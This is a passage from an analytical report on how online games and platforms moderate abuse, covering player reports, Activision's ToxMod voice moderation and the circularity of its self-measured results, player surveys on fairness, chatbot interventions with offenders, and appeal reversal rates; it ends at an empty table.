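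Since patch 26.10, players have been able to vote again, but in a different way. Teams can vote to end a match early, without losing ranking points, if somebody has severely sabotaged it (David, 2026, *Patch 26.10 Lets League of Legends Players End Ruined Games Early*). Unlike the Tribunal, this gives the victims an immediate remedy.

### When reports count as votes

A company can also let reports trigger the penalty without a jury. Blackburn and Kwak describe how Valve did this in *Dota 2*, where reports of abusive communication led to players being automatically muted for a set period. Valve's developers said that abuse had fallen significantly, while players complained that it continued and that others were using reports to harass innocent people. Both accounts could be true, since a system can mute many abusive players and some innocent ones.

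Reports are a poor count of offences, as the League of Legends archive shows. Kwak and colleagues found an average of only 1.8 reports per match, although four to nine people could have witnessed the conduct and the data left out matches that nobody reported. Losing teams filed more reports. Players accused of deliberate feeding or helping the enemy had won fewer than 15% of those matches, partly because such conduct loses matches and partly, it seems, because losers look for someone to blame. Players also knew that Riot did not punish anyone for being "unskilled", and Blackburn and Kwak suggest that some chose a punishable category instead.

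Kwak and colleagues found that the odds of opponents reporting a player for sabotage were 16 times as high when somebody had typed "report" in the chat that both teams could see. They call this a 16-fold rise in probability, but an odds ratio exaggerates the change in probability when reports are fairly common. If 5% of opponents would have reported without a request, odds 16 times as high correspond to about 46%. Blatant sabotage probably prompts both the request and the reports, so the request may not cause the whole increase. They recommend that games encourage people to report. That would bring in more evidence, but a persuasive player could also get someone punished for playing badly.

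Four friends who play with a stranger can file four reports that reflect only one opinion. Riot's Leung-Harrison has complained about frustrated players who report entire teams, according to Saudi Gazette. A system that counts at most one report per match, or gives less weight to reports from people who play together, would be harder to abuse this way.

Such safeguards would do less to protect someone whose style of play is permitted but unpopular. One player told Kou and Nardi that people could now get reported for not following the "meta", the current standard strategy, because this counted as failing to support the team. Suppose a game penalises anyone who has been reported in at least 10 of their last 100 matches. A player reported in 5% of matches has about a 3% chance of being penalised. If the player switches to an unusual strategy and is reported in 15% of matches, the chance rises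 to about 94%. The player may have broken no rule, even if every report is sincere and comes from a different person.

A behaviour score can make player reports count against someone long after the match. Whether that is fair depends mainly on what counts towards the score. Xbox bases strikes on enforcement decisions, not directly on reports, so a crowd cannot add a strike unless Xbox also finds a violation. This protects unpopular players better than a score based directly on reports, as long as whoever makes the decision does not treat the number of complaints as proof. A mistaken strike can still make the next penalty heavier unless the player wins an appeal.

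A behaviour score has to put different offences on one scale. If a swear word adds one strike and a racist insult adds three, the company has decided that three swear words are as bad as one racist insult. Players who agree that both should be against the rules could easily disagree about that ratio.

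## Automated voice and text moderation in games

Systems that depend on player reports miss abuse that players do not report. In August 2023 Activision, which publishes the *Call of Duty* shooting games, began to monitor voice chat with ToxMod software. Only about one in five users had reported the abuse it found, according to Call of Duty's *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* (January 2024). Activision and Modulate, the Boston start-up that makes ToxMod, have since announced large falls in abuse. Most of the measurements came from ToxMod itself, so it is hard to establish whether players became less abusive.

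### From a voice clip to a penalty

Analysing every conversation in full would cost too much, so ToxMod starts with a cheaper scan for signs of trouble. Examples in *Hearing the Problem* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2025) include shouting, crying, a player going unusually quiet, and an adult drawing a child into a one-to-one conversation. The choice of signs affects who gets caught, because the scan may miss a calmly spoken slur and flag a player who shouts about a missed shot.

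ToxMod then examines the selected clips more closely. According to Modulate's *The Impact of AI Voice Moderation on the Call of Duty*, this stage is meant to separate banter from harassment by analyzing slang, tone of voice, cultural references and the exchange between the players. TechSpot reports that the software also estimates the apparent age and gender of speakers and listeners. The same words could therefore be rated differently depending on who says and hears them. That may be sensible when an adult is talking to a child, but it is harder to justify when two adults trade the same insult.

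Finally, ToxMod ranks the cases by risk and sends likely violations to Activision. Modulate is a customer of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which says results arrive in less than 40 seconds.

Activision chooses the penalty. It can warn players or mute them in both voice and text chat, and it bans them only after repeated violations. Its code of conduct forbids harassment, hate speech and any "offensive or harmful language", which taken literally would cover most trash talk. Activision says it does not target players' "competitive spirit", so the line between acceptable trash talk and a violation depends on how the two companies tune the software and how moderators judge individual cases.

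Accounts differ on whether a person always reviews a case before the penalty. Modulate's chief executive, Mike Pappas, says in GamesIndustry.biz's *Modulate* that human moderators always make the final decision. But in a fictional example by Olaizola Rosenblat, the system restricts an extremist recruiter's chat while a moderator is still reviewing the recording. Activision penalised more than 2 million accounts for offences in voice chat in about five months, or some 13,000 a day. At one minute per case, reviewing them all would take about 28 people working eight-hour shifts. A company of Activision's size could do this, but its progress reports do not include the number of cases a person reviewed.

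Text chat goes through a different system, Microsoft's Community Sift, which can block a message before anyone sees it. It blocked over 45 million messages between November 2023 and October 2024, according to Call of Duty's October 2024 progress report. This is a count of messages rather than players, so a player who tries five spellings of a slur may add five to the total.

### The published results

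The main figures for voice chat come from Activision's progress reports, Olaizola Rosenblat's case study and GamesBeat's *How ToxMod's AI impacted toxicity in Call of Duty voice chat*. The latest are in Call of Duty's *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025).

| Period | Game and region | Result | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, from August 2023 | *Modern Warfare II* and *Warzone*, North America | 50% less exposure | Not stated | GamesBeat |
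| Same trial | *Call of Duty*, North America | 25–33% less exposure; 28% higher retention | Venues without voice moderation (for retention) | Olaizola Rosenblat |
| From November 2023 | *Modern Warfare III*, worldwide except Asia | 25% less exposure; 8% fewer repeat offenders | Previous month, for repeat offenders | GamesBeat |
| November 2023 to January 2024 | *Modern Warfare III*, worldwide except Asia | About 50% fewer players exposed to severe abuse | Since the game's launch | Call of Duty |
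| January to October 2024 | *Call of Duty*, worldwide except Asia | 43% less exposure | January 2024 | Call of Duty |
| June to October 2024 | *Modern Warfare III* and *Warzone* | 67% fewer repeat offenders | Before a change in enforcement | Call of Duty |
| July 2024 | *Call of Duty* | 80% of penalised players did not reoffend | None | Call of Duty |
| December 2024 to November 2025 | *Black Ops 6* and *Warzone* | Repeat offence rates down 43% and 38% | December 2024 | Call of Duty |

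Sources disagree about where the best-known figure, the 50% reduction, comes from. GamesBeat links it to the North American trial and gives 25% for *Modern Warfare III*. Activision links it to *Modern Warfare III*, and Olaizola Rosenblat reports it for both. Several of these claims could be true at once, because exposure to any toxicity and exposure to severe abuse are different measures. "50% less toxicity" is therefore hard to interpret without the game, the period and the definition of toxicity.

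The 8% figure is ambiguous too. If the number of repeat offenders fell by 8% every month, it would be down by about a third after five months. If 8% was the whole decline since the rollout, the effect was small.

The 80% figure is much higher than an earlier one, but the two may cover different lengths of time. In August 2023, before the rollout of ToxMod, only 20% of players did not reoffend after a first warning, according to Gamecytus' *Read the Call of Duty Voice Chat Moderation Q&A* (2023). Activision gives no follow-up period for the 20%, while the 80% seems to describe what penalised players did in one month, July 2024. If each player had a 20% chance of reoffending in any month, 80% would stay out of trouble in a given month, but only 0.8⁷, or 21%, would do so for seven months in a row. The two figures could therefore describe the same behaviour. The same problem affects Riot's reform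 rates.

### What the control group shows

The North American trial should provide the best evidence, because it had a control group. ToxMod evidently monitored both groups, since Modulate gives its data for both, but moderators acted on its findings only in the treatment group. In the control group, at least 25% of *Modern Warfare II* players encountered severe harassment. About 90% of the offences ToxMod detected in that group concerned gender or sex, and the rest concerned race or culture.

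Modulate does not explain how Activision formed the groups. Olaizola Rosenblat describes a comparison between venues with and without voice moderation. If players could move between the venues, the control group would have benefited too, because a muted player is silent everywhere. The trial would then understate the effect of moderation. If Activision chose the moderated venues for a reason such as the kind of player they attracted, the groups may have differed from the start.

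Modulate also reports more active players in the treatment group. GamesIndustry.biz reports a gain of 6.3% after three days and 27.9% after 21 days in one unnamed game. This is almost certainly the same trial, because Modulate's case study compares the groups at the same intervals and Olaizola Rosenblat reports a 28% gain.

Less exposure to severe abuse can hardly explain a gain that large. If moderation halved exposure, it spared about 12.5% of players. If all of them stayed but would otherwise have quit, retention rose by 12.5 percentage points, which is a 27.9% gain only if 45% of the control group (0.125/0.279) was still playing on day 21. If some of the spared players would have stayed anyway, the control group's retention would have to be lower still. Milder abuse may also drive people away, or friends may leave together, but the groups may also have differed in something other than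 moderation.

### When the detector measures its own success

PC Gamer was sceptical of the 2024 results because every number came from Activision, which has an interest in looking successful. A less obvious problem is that ToxMod's verdicts are used both to define toxicity and to measure how much remains. If there are V real violations and ToxMod detects a share r of them, it counts rV, ignoring false alarms. A 43% fall in that count could mean that V fell by 43%, or that V stayed the same and r fell from 70% to 40%.

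Detection could fall because players learn which words to avoid, or because the companies retune the software. Abusive players could also leave the game or, as Dot Esports suggests, take their conversations to Discord. Others may talk less, including players who never broke a rule but worry about being misunderstood.

Exposure to flagged players may also fall because people play less. *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games* (Morrier, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2025) analysed 15.6 million matches from the first month of *Modern Warfare III*. ToxMod flagged players in 0.037% of cases, counting each player once per match, or roughly one flagged player in every 200 matches. The average player took part in 24 matches, which gives about an 11% chance of being in a match with a flagged player during the month. With 12 matches, the chance would have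 been about 6%. Play is usually most intensive at a game's launch, so the number of players exposed could almost halve in the following months without any change in how people talk.

To tell these explanations apart, Activision could save a random sample of recordings from each month and have people label them under one fixed rule, without knowing the date or ToxMod's verdict.

| Explanation for fewer detected violations | What the labelled recordings would show |
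|---|---|
| Players became less abusive | Fewer violations per hour of speech, including among people who played throughout |
| Players talk or play less | The same rate per hour, but fewer hours of speech |
| Players evade detection | The same rate per hour, with more violations that ToxMod misses |
| Abusive players left | A lower rate overall, but no change among those who stayed |
| The companies changed the settings | The same rate per hour, and as many flags as before when the old version of ToxMod analyses the new recordings |

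Such a sample would have to be large. At the rate in Morrier and colleagues' data, finding 100 violations would take about 270,000 recordings, each covering one player in one match. Activision could reduce the work by oversampling recordings with high ToxMod scores, as long as it also included some with low scores and weighted each group by its share of all recordings. Without the low-scoring recordings, Activision could not learn from the sample what ToxMod misses.

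Activision has published one measure that does not come from ToxMod. Social media mentions of disruptive gameplay fell by 46% in early 2025 compared with the previous five months. But *Black Ops 6* came out in October 2024, and people discuss a new game more than an old one. The share of posts about the game that mention disruption would be more informative than the number of such posts.

### What player reports show about penalties

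Player reports provide another measure that does not depend on ToxMod. *Online Moderation in Competitive Action Games* (Li, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers from Caltech and Activision, used them to examine penalties in *Modern Warfare II* in early 2023, before the ToxMod trial. The study included only players whose offences a human moderator had confirmed. It compared players penalised on the day they were reported with players penalised at least a week later, using the second group's behaviour between the report and the penalty as the no-penalty baseline. It adjusted for differences in how well and how actively people played.

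Moderation reduced reports per match by 31% for offensive text chat and 46% for offensive usernames. For voice chat, the reduction was 30% with milder penalties and 25% with stricter ones. Stricter voice penalties therefore seem to have had no added benefit, but they reduced the number of days on which players played at least one match by 21%, compared with 7% for milder ones. Speed mattered more than severity, as a penalty within three days was followed by 30% fewer reports for voice offences and 42% fewer for text offences than a penalty delayed by at least a week.

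The comparison between penalties and no penalty probably exaggerates the benefit of penalties. Li and colleagues say that some delays occurred because a player had to collect a certain number of reports before moderators acted. If that number were five, someone who got one report and then behaved well would never reach it and would drop out of the study, while someone who kept offending would stay in the delayed group. That group would then look worse than unpunished players in general. Muting also prevents a player from offending by voice, so it may account for some of the decline in offenses after a voice penalty even if the player's behavior hasn't improved.

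Player reports are also biased. Windows Central describes Activision research in which hostility to outsiders led to too many reports and bystanders' inaction led to too few. But these biases differ from ToxMod's, so if ToxMod's detections, player reports and the toxicity that human labelers found in random recordings all fell together, the most likely explanation would be a real improvement in conduct.

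### What it means to optimise for retention

Companies also want to know whether abuse drives players away. *Uncovering the Effect of Toxicity on Player Engagement and its Propagation* (Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez, 2024) estimates this from ToxMod's data on *Modern Warfare III*. Simply comparing players who encounter abuse with those who don't would be misleading, because the first group may differ in other ways or may provoke the abuse. The paper therefore uses an instrumental variable, which changes a person's exposure to abuse but affects their later behaviour only through that exposure. One possible instrument is the past conduct of strangers whom the game assigns to a match. This could fail if habitually abusive players are also better at the game, because losing to them, rather than the abuse, might make people stop playing.

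Researchers found that exposure to toxic language reduced players' engagement and made them more likely to use it themselves. In *CalTech x Activision Research*, a summary for Modulate, Mark F. (2025) reports that exposed players took longer to join their next match. Abuse from opponents had the largest effect on engagement, especially after a defeat. Abuse from teammates in the same party, a group who had chosen to play together, spread most readily but delayed the next match less.

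Mark F. concludes that a company trying to keep players should prioritize abuse from opponents after losses, while one trying to stop abuse from spreading should focus on parties. The same data support different enforcement policies, depending on the goal. Neither goal reflects how much the abuse hurts. A company that tracks only retention would count a player who leaves over one mild joke as a loss, but not a player who endures racist insults every evening because all their friends play the game.

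A company that wants to retain players also has reason to be lenient with certain offenders. Li and colleagues found that skilled players cut back their play more than others after a penalty. A system that maximised playing time would therefore punish skilled players less for the same words, even though their reported misconduct also fell more. Such a system would also favour the milder voice penalties, which are in the punished player's interest too.

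Pappas's business case for ToxMod depends on the software retaining players, an effect that the published trial does not establish well. He imagines a game with a million monthly users that loses 100,000 of them a month to toxicity. At $1 per user, the loss is $100,000, ten times the assumed price of ToxMod. The calculation assumes that ToxMod would retain all of these users. It would need to retain only 10% of them to break even, so the purchase could still make sense with a much smaller effect.

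### Choosing which players to monitor

Voice analysis is expensive enough that a company may want to monitor only some players. Morrier and colleagues treat this as a decision made before each match. Monitoring a player is worthwhile if the probability of an offence exceeds the cost of monitoring that player for the match divided by the value of catching an offender. Since ToxMod flagged the average player in only about one match in 2,700, monitoring everyone makes sense only if catching an offender is worth at least about 2,700 times that cost.

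A new game has no data from which to estimate those probabilities. The researchers therefore used an algorithm called LinUCB, which monitors a player when

predicted probability + δ × standard error > c

The standard error measures how uncertain the prediction is, and δ sets how much monitoring the company is willing to devote to learning. At first the algorithm monitors many players whose risk is uncertain. As daily updates make its predictions more precise, it concentrates on players with a high predicted risk.

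The predictions used eight facts available before a match, including skill, recent reports and whether friends were playing together. When the algorithm monitored 30% of cases, it caught 72% of the offences that ToxMod had flagged. A simpler method, which monitored people at random and kept monitoring anyone it found offending, caught 48%. With half of all cases monitored, the algorithm caught 85% and the simpler method caught 66%.

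This result does not quite show that toxicity depends more on circumstances than on a small group of habitual offenders, though the researchers take it as evidence of that. Activision was already muting people, so a player's past offences would predict fewer new ones because some offenders could no longer speak. The simpler method also had no data on most players' history. Circumstances are clearly useful for deciding where to look, but the natural next step would be to test a system that uses both circumstances and past offences.

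The predictors also raise questions of fairness. Other things being equal, players with a friend on their team had at least 4.8 times the odds of being flagged. Friends may be more abusive together, but they probably also talk more, and ToxMod may mistake their banter for abuse. Since the algorithm treats ToxMod's flags as correct, such mistakes would lead it to monitor friends more. Reports a player had filed also raised their predicted risk, and ten of these counted about as much as one report against them. Players who knew this might stop reporting abuse.

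Selective monitoring also affects published trends. If a company switched from monitoring everyone to monitoring only the 30% whom LinUCB selects, detected violations would fall by 28% even if nobody behaved differently.

### Other games and more recent results

Rockstar uses ToxMod in *Grand Theft Auto Online*, where voice chat is off by default. Modulate's *Voice Moderation in Grand Theft Auto Online* reports that average daily violations fell by about 35% during 2025. The share of players who committed a violation in a given week fell from 3.2% in October 2023 to 0.49% by the end of 2025. A violation is an incident that ToxMod scores at 15 or higher, so the measurement is as circular as Activision's. People check a weekly sample of ToxMod's detections, and more than 98% were correct. That is good evidence that few flags were mistakes, but precision can stay at 98% while the software misses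 more and more abuse.

Rockstar and Modulate also studied anger in 20,000 players, using a score that ToxMod assigns to tone of voice. Players recently exposed to abuse had anger scores up to 50% higher, and very angry players were up to 50% more likely to log off within 15 minutes. Modulate concludes that abuse makes "rage quitting" up to 50% more likely, but this does not follow from the two results. For example, if abuse raised the share of very angry players from 10% to 15%, and 30% of very angry players logged off compared with 20% of others, the share of all players logging off would rise from 21% to 21.5%, an increase of about 2%. Modulate also says that the data are correlational.

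Ubisoft had earlier used text chat from *Rainbow Six Siege* to develop ToxBuster. Modulate's 2026 case study, *How Rainbow Six® Siege Took Back Its Voice Chat with ToxMod*, describes a four-week trial without penalties, during which ToxMod had to learn that "let's kill him" is an ordinary instruction in the game. Ubisoft began enforcement on 17 September 2025. Within two weeks, the toxicity rate per session had fallen from about 37% to 8%.

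The fall from 37% to 8% may be overstated because of its starting point. On the first day of enforcement, ToxMod flagged 2.5 times as many incidents as in the week before. If the 37% comes from that day and the rate rose by the same factor as the number of incidents, the earlier rate was about 15%. The fall to 8% would then be 46%, close to the 50% reduction in the most serious incidents that Modulate reports separately.

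The share of weekly community discussion about toxic voice chat gives Ubisoft a useful measure that is independent of ToxMod. That share had been a few percent for five years, and the topic disappeared within three months of the launch. The case study gives the earlier share as 2–4% in one place and 3–8% in another, but the disappearance of a long-standing complaint soon after a change is still better evidence than ToxMod's own count. Some players complained of censorship instead, so part of the discussion may have been counted under another topic. Ubisoft later limited ToxMod to players with a certain number of reports or earlier penalties, which makes new totals hard to compare with the old ones.

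Xbox uses complaints to evaluate its message filters. In 2025, complaints about spam fell by 90%, and complaints about messages from non-friends fell by 23%. If the 23% figure includes spam, and spam made up about a quarter of those complaints in 2024, the fall in spam would explain the entire decline, and complaints about insults and threats might not have changed. Xbox also cannot use complaints to find harmless messages that the filters wrongly blocked, because the recipients never saw them.

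In 2019, before ToxMod, the competitive gaming platform FACEIT announced that toxic messages in *Counter-Strike* had fallen by about 20% after its text moderator, Minerva, began to warn and ban players. This evidence was also circular, because Minerva itself had identified the toxic messages. In 2024 Roblox, a platform for games made by its users, made outside checks easier by publishing a version of its voice classifier. Researchers can run it on recordings they have labelled themselves, which tests its accuracy but not whether people on Roblox behave better.

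Activision and Modulate have also started to count good behaviour. Modulate's *Prosocial Voice in Call of Duty®: Warzone™* defines it as compliments, helpful coordination and attempts to calm others down. Between December 2025 and February 2026, ToxMod found such speech in only 2.5% of North American matches. That seems far too low for a team game when even "coming up behind you" counts, so ToxMod probably missed most of it. If Activision rewarded players on this basis, the rewards would depend heavily on whose good behaviour ToxMod happened to detect.

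### Differences by language and region

The trial covered only English in North America. Activision says voice moderation in Spanish and Portuguese began with *Modern Warfare III*, although Morrier and colleagues say ToxMod supported only English during the game's first month. French and German followed in October 2024. In November 2025 Activision was about to add Italian and to extend voice moderation to Australia and New Zealand, which the earlier description "worldwide except Asia" had implied were already covered.

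Activision's published trends combine all supported languages. When it adds a language, the number of detected violations can rise even if conduct in that language is improving, and a fall in English violations could hide a lack of progress in Portuguese. Reporting violations per hour of speech for each language would show whether the system works equally well for everyone it covers.

Text moderation covers more languages than voice moderation, with 20 by August 2024, including Polish, Turkish, Japanese and Korean. The same rule is therefore enforced differently in speech and writing. At the end of 2025, Community Sift could block an insult typed in Polish, but ToxMod was unlikely to flag a player who said it aloud.

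## Surveys, interviews and experiments with the people who are judged

Researchers have asked players and users directly what they think of their punishment, which companies' figures on abuse and repeat offences do not show. The answers often mix up whether a person accepts a decision, whether the decision applied the rule correctly, and whether the rule is just.

*Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook suspended the account of Lance Brown Eyes under a policy that required real names. Brown Eyes was his real name, so Facebook had misapplied the policy. Someone using an invented name to hide from a violent former partner would have broken the policy but could reasonably call it unjust. A third person might accept a mistaken suspension because arguing is too much trouble. Surveys can directly measure whether people accept a decision.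 Checking whether the decision was correct requires comparing the conduct with the rule, and no survey can settle whether the rule is just.

### Why players report, and whom they trust

In *I Don't Have Faith in the Developers to Use My Feedback*, Yin, Shen and Xiao (2026) surveyed 98 people with experience of reporting systems in games, recruited through the paid research site Prolific, and interviewed 19 players who had reported others. Survey respondents rated their motives for reporting on a scale from 1 to 5. "To make the game a better place for everyone" averaged 4.59, while satisfaction or closure averaged 3.10.

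The researchers warn that survey respondents may have overstated the nobler motive. Players were franker in the interviews, where one admitted to having reported people "for fun, if I lost or something" and another said that players who have just lost look for someone to blame. Most interviewees had both kinds of motive, so a company cannot use the survey averages to work out how many of its reports are sincere.

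Respondents were lukewarm about whether their reports had the consequences they expected (3.32 out of 5), but they intended to keep reporting even when the outcome disappointed them (3.93). In the interviews, trust often depended on the company's general reputation. A *Dota 2* player trusted Valve because it was known for doing things properly. A player of the mobile game *Golf Battle* expected nothing from a developer that seemed interested mainly in purchases. These opinions don't show how accurately either company handles reports.

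Another interviewee thought something might be wrong with the system if a reported player went unpunished. But the report could be mistaken, and a company that wanted to please this interviewee would punish more people. Some games notify players when a report has led to a penalty, but one interviewee suspected that these messages were a "placebo" because they did not reveal the penalty.

### How players talk about permanent bans

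*Punishment and Its Discontents* (Kou, 2021), which followed the interviews about the Tribunal, analyses 197 public threads about permanent bans, with 7,142 comments, from the main *League of Legends* subreddit. At the time, penalties for an account rose from a 10-game chat restriction to a 25-game one, then a two-week suspension and finally a permanent ban.

Kou found that players talked about the bans in five ways. Some saw them as deserved retribution, and others as a way to rid the community of a few people who could not change. A third group discussed them as business decisions, since Riot loses a customer with a ban but a replacement account may bring in new spending. A fourth argued that bans only move toxic players to other accounts. The fifth complained that nobody outside Riot could see how the system decided.

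One banned player admitted saying bad things but claimed to meet far worse players in every game. The complaint was about consistency, and the player did not dispute the facts or, apparently, the rule. A reviewer who looked only at this player's chat could not assess that complaint, and the player could not assess it properly without knowing whether Riot had later punished the others.

*Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) treats consistency as part of a fair procedure, along with transparency and voice. It cites research in which LGBTQ+ people, disabled people, people of colour and sex workers experienced more frequent and more severe moderation than other users under the same policies.

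Kou concludes that permanent bans do less to discipline players than to create a stereotype of "the most toxic player". The threads support the claim about the stereotype, which many posters plainly believed in. They are weak evidence about discipline, because posts about bans do not show how banned players behaved afterward.

### Explanations and perceived fairness

For *Transparency, Fairness, and Coping*, Ma, Li and Kou (2023) surveyed 291 players in May 2022 about their experience of punishment, and analysed 290 of the responses. They distinguished four kinds of fairness. Outcome fairness concerns the decision itself, and procedural fairness concerns how the company reached it. Retributive fairness requires a penalty proportionate to the offence. Restorative fairness requires that both the offender and the victim have a say.

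Players who had received an explanation rated moderation as more transparent and as fairer in all four senses. Explanations mattered more for perceived fairness than the type of penalty did. Perceived fairness was a better predictor than perceived transparency of how players said they would cope with a punishment.

A survey of this kind cannot show that explanations cause people to see a penalty as fair. A company can easily explain a ban for a racial slur by quoting the slur, and the player will probably also find that ban easier to accept than one for vaguely "disruptive" play. The clarity of the offence would then account for both the explanation and the sense of fairness. Coping is also different from reform, because it includes finding a solution to the problem, which a banned player might do by opening a new account.

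An experiment avoids the first difficulty by varying the explanation while keeping the decision the same. *Explainable moderation in multiplayer games* (Holland, Sparrow and colleagues, 2026) compared players' reactions to six explanations of an automated temporary ban. Methods from research on explainable AI had only minor benefits over the best explanation that games already use. Perceived fairness and players' emotional response depended most on whether the explanation included evidence.

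That result is useful because evidence helps make decisions correct as well as accepted. A player who sees the offending line can point out that somebody else typed it, or that it was a joke between friends. A well-written explanation without evidence might calm the player but leave a wrong decision in place.

### Who decides, and whether an appeal helps

Perceived legitimacy is the belief that whoever made a decision had the right to make it. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users moderation decisions and randomly attributed each one to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Every participant saw decisions attributed to several of these, so the researchers could compare one person's reactions to different decision-makers.

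Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries, but whether they agreed with a decision affected its perceived legitimacy more than who had made it. Approval ratings therefore cannot replace a test of accuracy. If 40% of players think "uninstall, you're trash" should be allowed, a system that correctly applies a rule against it will look illegitimate to many of them, and one that wrongly lets the message through may please them. The participants were judging as bystanders, however, and people whose own accounts are at stake may care more about the process.

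In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios report a large online experiment that compared several ways of appealing an automated decision with having no appeal. None of the appeal designs made people see the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made them feel more in control.

The text of the appeals suggests one reason for the null result. People disputed the decision itself, but also objected to automation, inconsistent enforcement and the whole purpose of moderating content. A reviewer who can only uphold or reverse one decision cannot address most of these objections. Appeals can still correct mistakes, whether or not people feel better for having them. In the later design workshops, participants from communities that had fared badly under moderation asked for representation, better communication and more compassion.

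### What happens when a community adds a rule

Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, studied what members say about how moderators run their communities. They collected 67,545 rules from 5,225 subreddits between April 2018 and December 2023, and used language models to classify the rules and find 3.8 million posts and comments about governance. In the average community, 11% of these posts and comments were positive, 57% neutral and 32% negative.

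Subreddits with rules about who may take part, such as a ban on very new accounts, had 1.83 percentage points more positive talk than those without, after adjustment for size and topic. Members may like such rules, but the rules also prevent the people they exclude from complaining in the subreddit. Rules that tell people what to do ("Be nice") were associated with more positive talk than rules that tell them what not to do ("Don't be mean").

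The researchers also examined 6,645 occasions when a community added a rule, comparing the year before with successive two-month periods afterwards. At first, positive talk rose by 0.61 points and negative talk fell by 0.77, but after about six months neither differed significantly from its earlier level. The initial change was small. The researchers equate 1.83 points with almost 24 comments a week in a very large community, so 0.61 points would be about eight comments a week.

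They suggest that a new rule shows members that the moderators are paying attention, which would explain why the effect fades. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group of similar communities that did not change their rules.

Moderators could also improve the figures by deleting criticism. Leibmann and colleagues consider such a bias very unlikely, because talk about governance makes up less than 1% of removed content. But it is also a small part of all content. Suppose 100 of 100,000 comments discuss governance, and moderators remove 5,000 comments, 1% of them about governance. They have then deleted 50 of the 100 governance comments. To rule out this bias, the researchers would need to know what share of governance comments moderators removed before and after each new rule.

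### Chatbots that talk to offenders

Some researchers would rather help people change than punish them, but few moderators have the time or patience to talk with everyone who posts abuse. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used chatbots for these conversations in a field experiment on seven subreddits. They invited people whose removed comments had a Perspective score of at least 0.7, or at least 0.85 if the removal was automatic. Of the 7,393 people invited, 893 agreed to take part without payment.

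The researchers then randomly assigned the volunteers to a chatbot or to a control group that had no conversation. Everyone in the control group had also agreed to talk, so willingness to talk could not explain a difference between the groups. The chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first wave, they asked about the removed comment, and one version told stories while another cited the community's norms. Many people found these chatbots condescending. In the second wave, the chatbots began with a broader question, either about what makes online conversations productive or about whether the person had ever behaved online in ways they weren't proud of.

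Among people who replied to the opening question, the share who reflected on their behaviour rose from 12% in the first wave to 34% in the second, and the share who were hostile fell from 29% to 11%. Some of this improvement may be due to differences in who took part. The first invitation mentioned the removed comment, and 20% of people accepted it, compared with 9% for the vaguer second invitation.

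The researchers tracked six outcomes over the four weeks after the removal: activity on Reddit, activity in the subreddit, average Perspective score, the share of comments scoring above 0.5, further removals by moderators and, in the second wave, suspension by Reddit. No chatbot had a statistically significant effect on any of them. The table shows the results for further removals.

| Chatbot | People assigned | Change in share with another comment removed, compared with control | 95% confidence interval |
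|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 106 | −1.5 points | −14.4 to +11.4 |
| Storytelling | 98 | −7.2 points | −20.3 to +6.0 |
| Community norms | 101 | +1.2 points | −11.8 to +14.2 |
| Productive conversations | 135 | +1.3 points | −8.6 to +11.1 |
| "Not proud" | 113 | −1.0 points | −11.4 to +9.4 |

The intervals are wide, so a useful effect remains possible, particularly for storytelling. The treatment was also weak. The median conversation had three messages from each side, and people who never answered the chatbot still counted as treated.

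Foote and colleagues estimate that about 70% of the control group in the first wave and 58% in the second had another comment removed within four weeks, so the sample as a whole had plenty of room for improvement. They suggest that the people who had good conversations rarely offended anyway, which left little to improve, but this may be true only of some. People who reflected in conversation also did not improve more than the rest. This counts against the researchers' idea of letting people reverse a ban by talking to a chatbot in good faith, since a banned user would soon learn what to say.

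The experiment's design also treated the removals as correct. The first chatbots were told to help people understand why their comment "was not appropriate". Yet a random sample of ten flagged comments includes a joke that Perspective scored 0.91, apparently about a pet whose owner had taught it to swear. Some participants protested that the chatbot lacked the context to judge them. A person who refuses to apologise for a harmless joke does not need rehabilitation. A better chatbot would first ask whether the removal was a mistake and pass any plausible objection to a moderator.

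### Who is missing

People who feel wronged by a ban have more reason to talk about it than people who accept it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 banned players believe their ban was a mistake. If 20% of them post about it, and 1% of the other 900 do, the forum will have 20 posters who believe their ban was a mistake and 9 who do not. That is about 69% of the banned players who post, compared with 10% of all banned players. Forums can also mislead in the other direction, because players who have never been banned join in to defend the system. Kou acknowledges that relying on one subreddit may have skewed the results.

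Studies that rely on volunteers have a different selection bias. The 12% who agreed to talk to a chatbot may have been unusually willing to reflect or unusually eager to argue. Paid surveys attract people who like taking surveys, and they easily miss players who quit after a ban. The chatbot experiment admitted only adults, and the youngest participants in Yin and colleagues' study were 18, although many punished players are teenagers.

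*‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* draws on interviews with people who had lost their accounts. It found that transgender users and sex workers in particular faced severe obstacles to getting them back. Interviews with such a small, one-sided sample can show how an appeal system fails people, but they cannot measure how often it does so.

A company could measure how many people accept penalties they should never have received, a group that hardly appears in forum complaints or appeals. It would have to draw a random sample from its own penalty records, including people who have left, and compare those who answer with those who don't. It could ask each person, in separate questions, whether they accept the penalty, whether they broke the rule as written, and whether they think the rule is fair. Reviewers who had not seen the answers could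 then judge whether each penalty was correct.

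## Appeal records and what a reversal rate measures

In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, EU users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission. The error rate across all moderation decisions may be different, because users choose which decisions to appeal, and people who feel wronged are more likely to do so.

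### What platforms and game companies report

Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' EU filings for the second half of 2025. The platforms published outcomes for 45.3 million complaints, and in 39.1% of those they reversed the original decision fully or in part. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose the outcomes. For games, the best figures come from Roblox's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) and from Microsoft's report on Xbox, which Pure Xbox's *Xbox Reveals Safety Data For 2025* (2026) summarises.

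| Service | Period | Appeals | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
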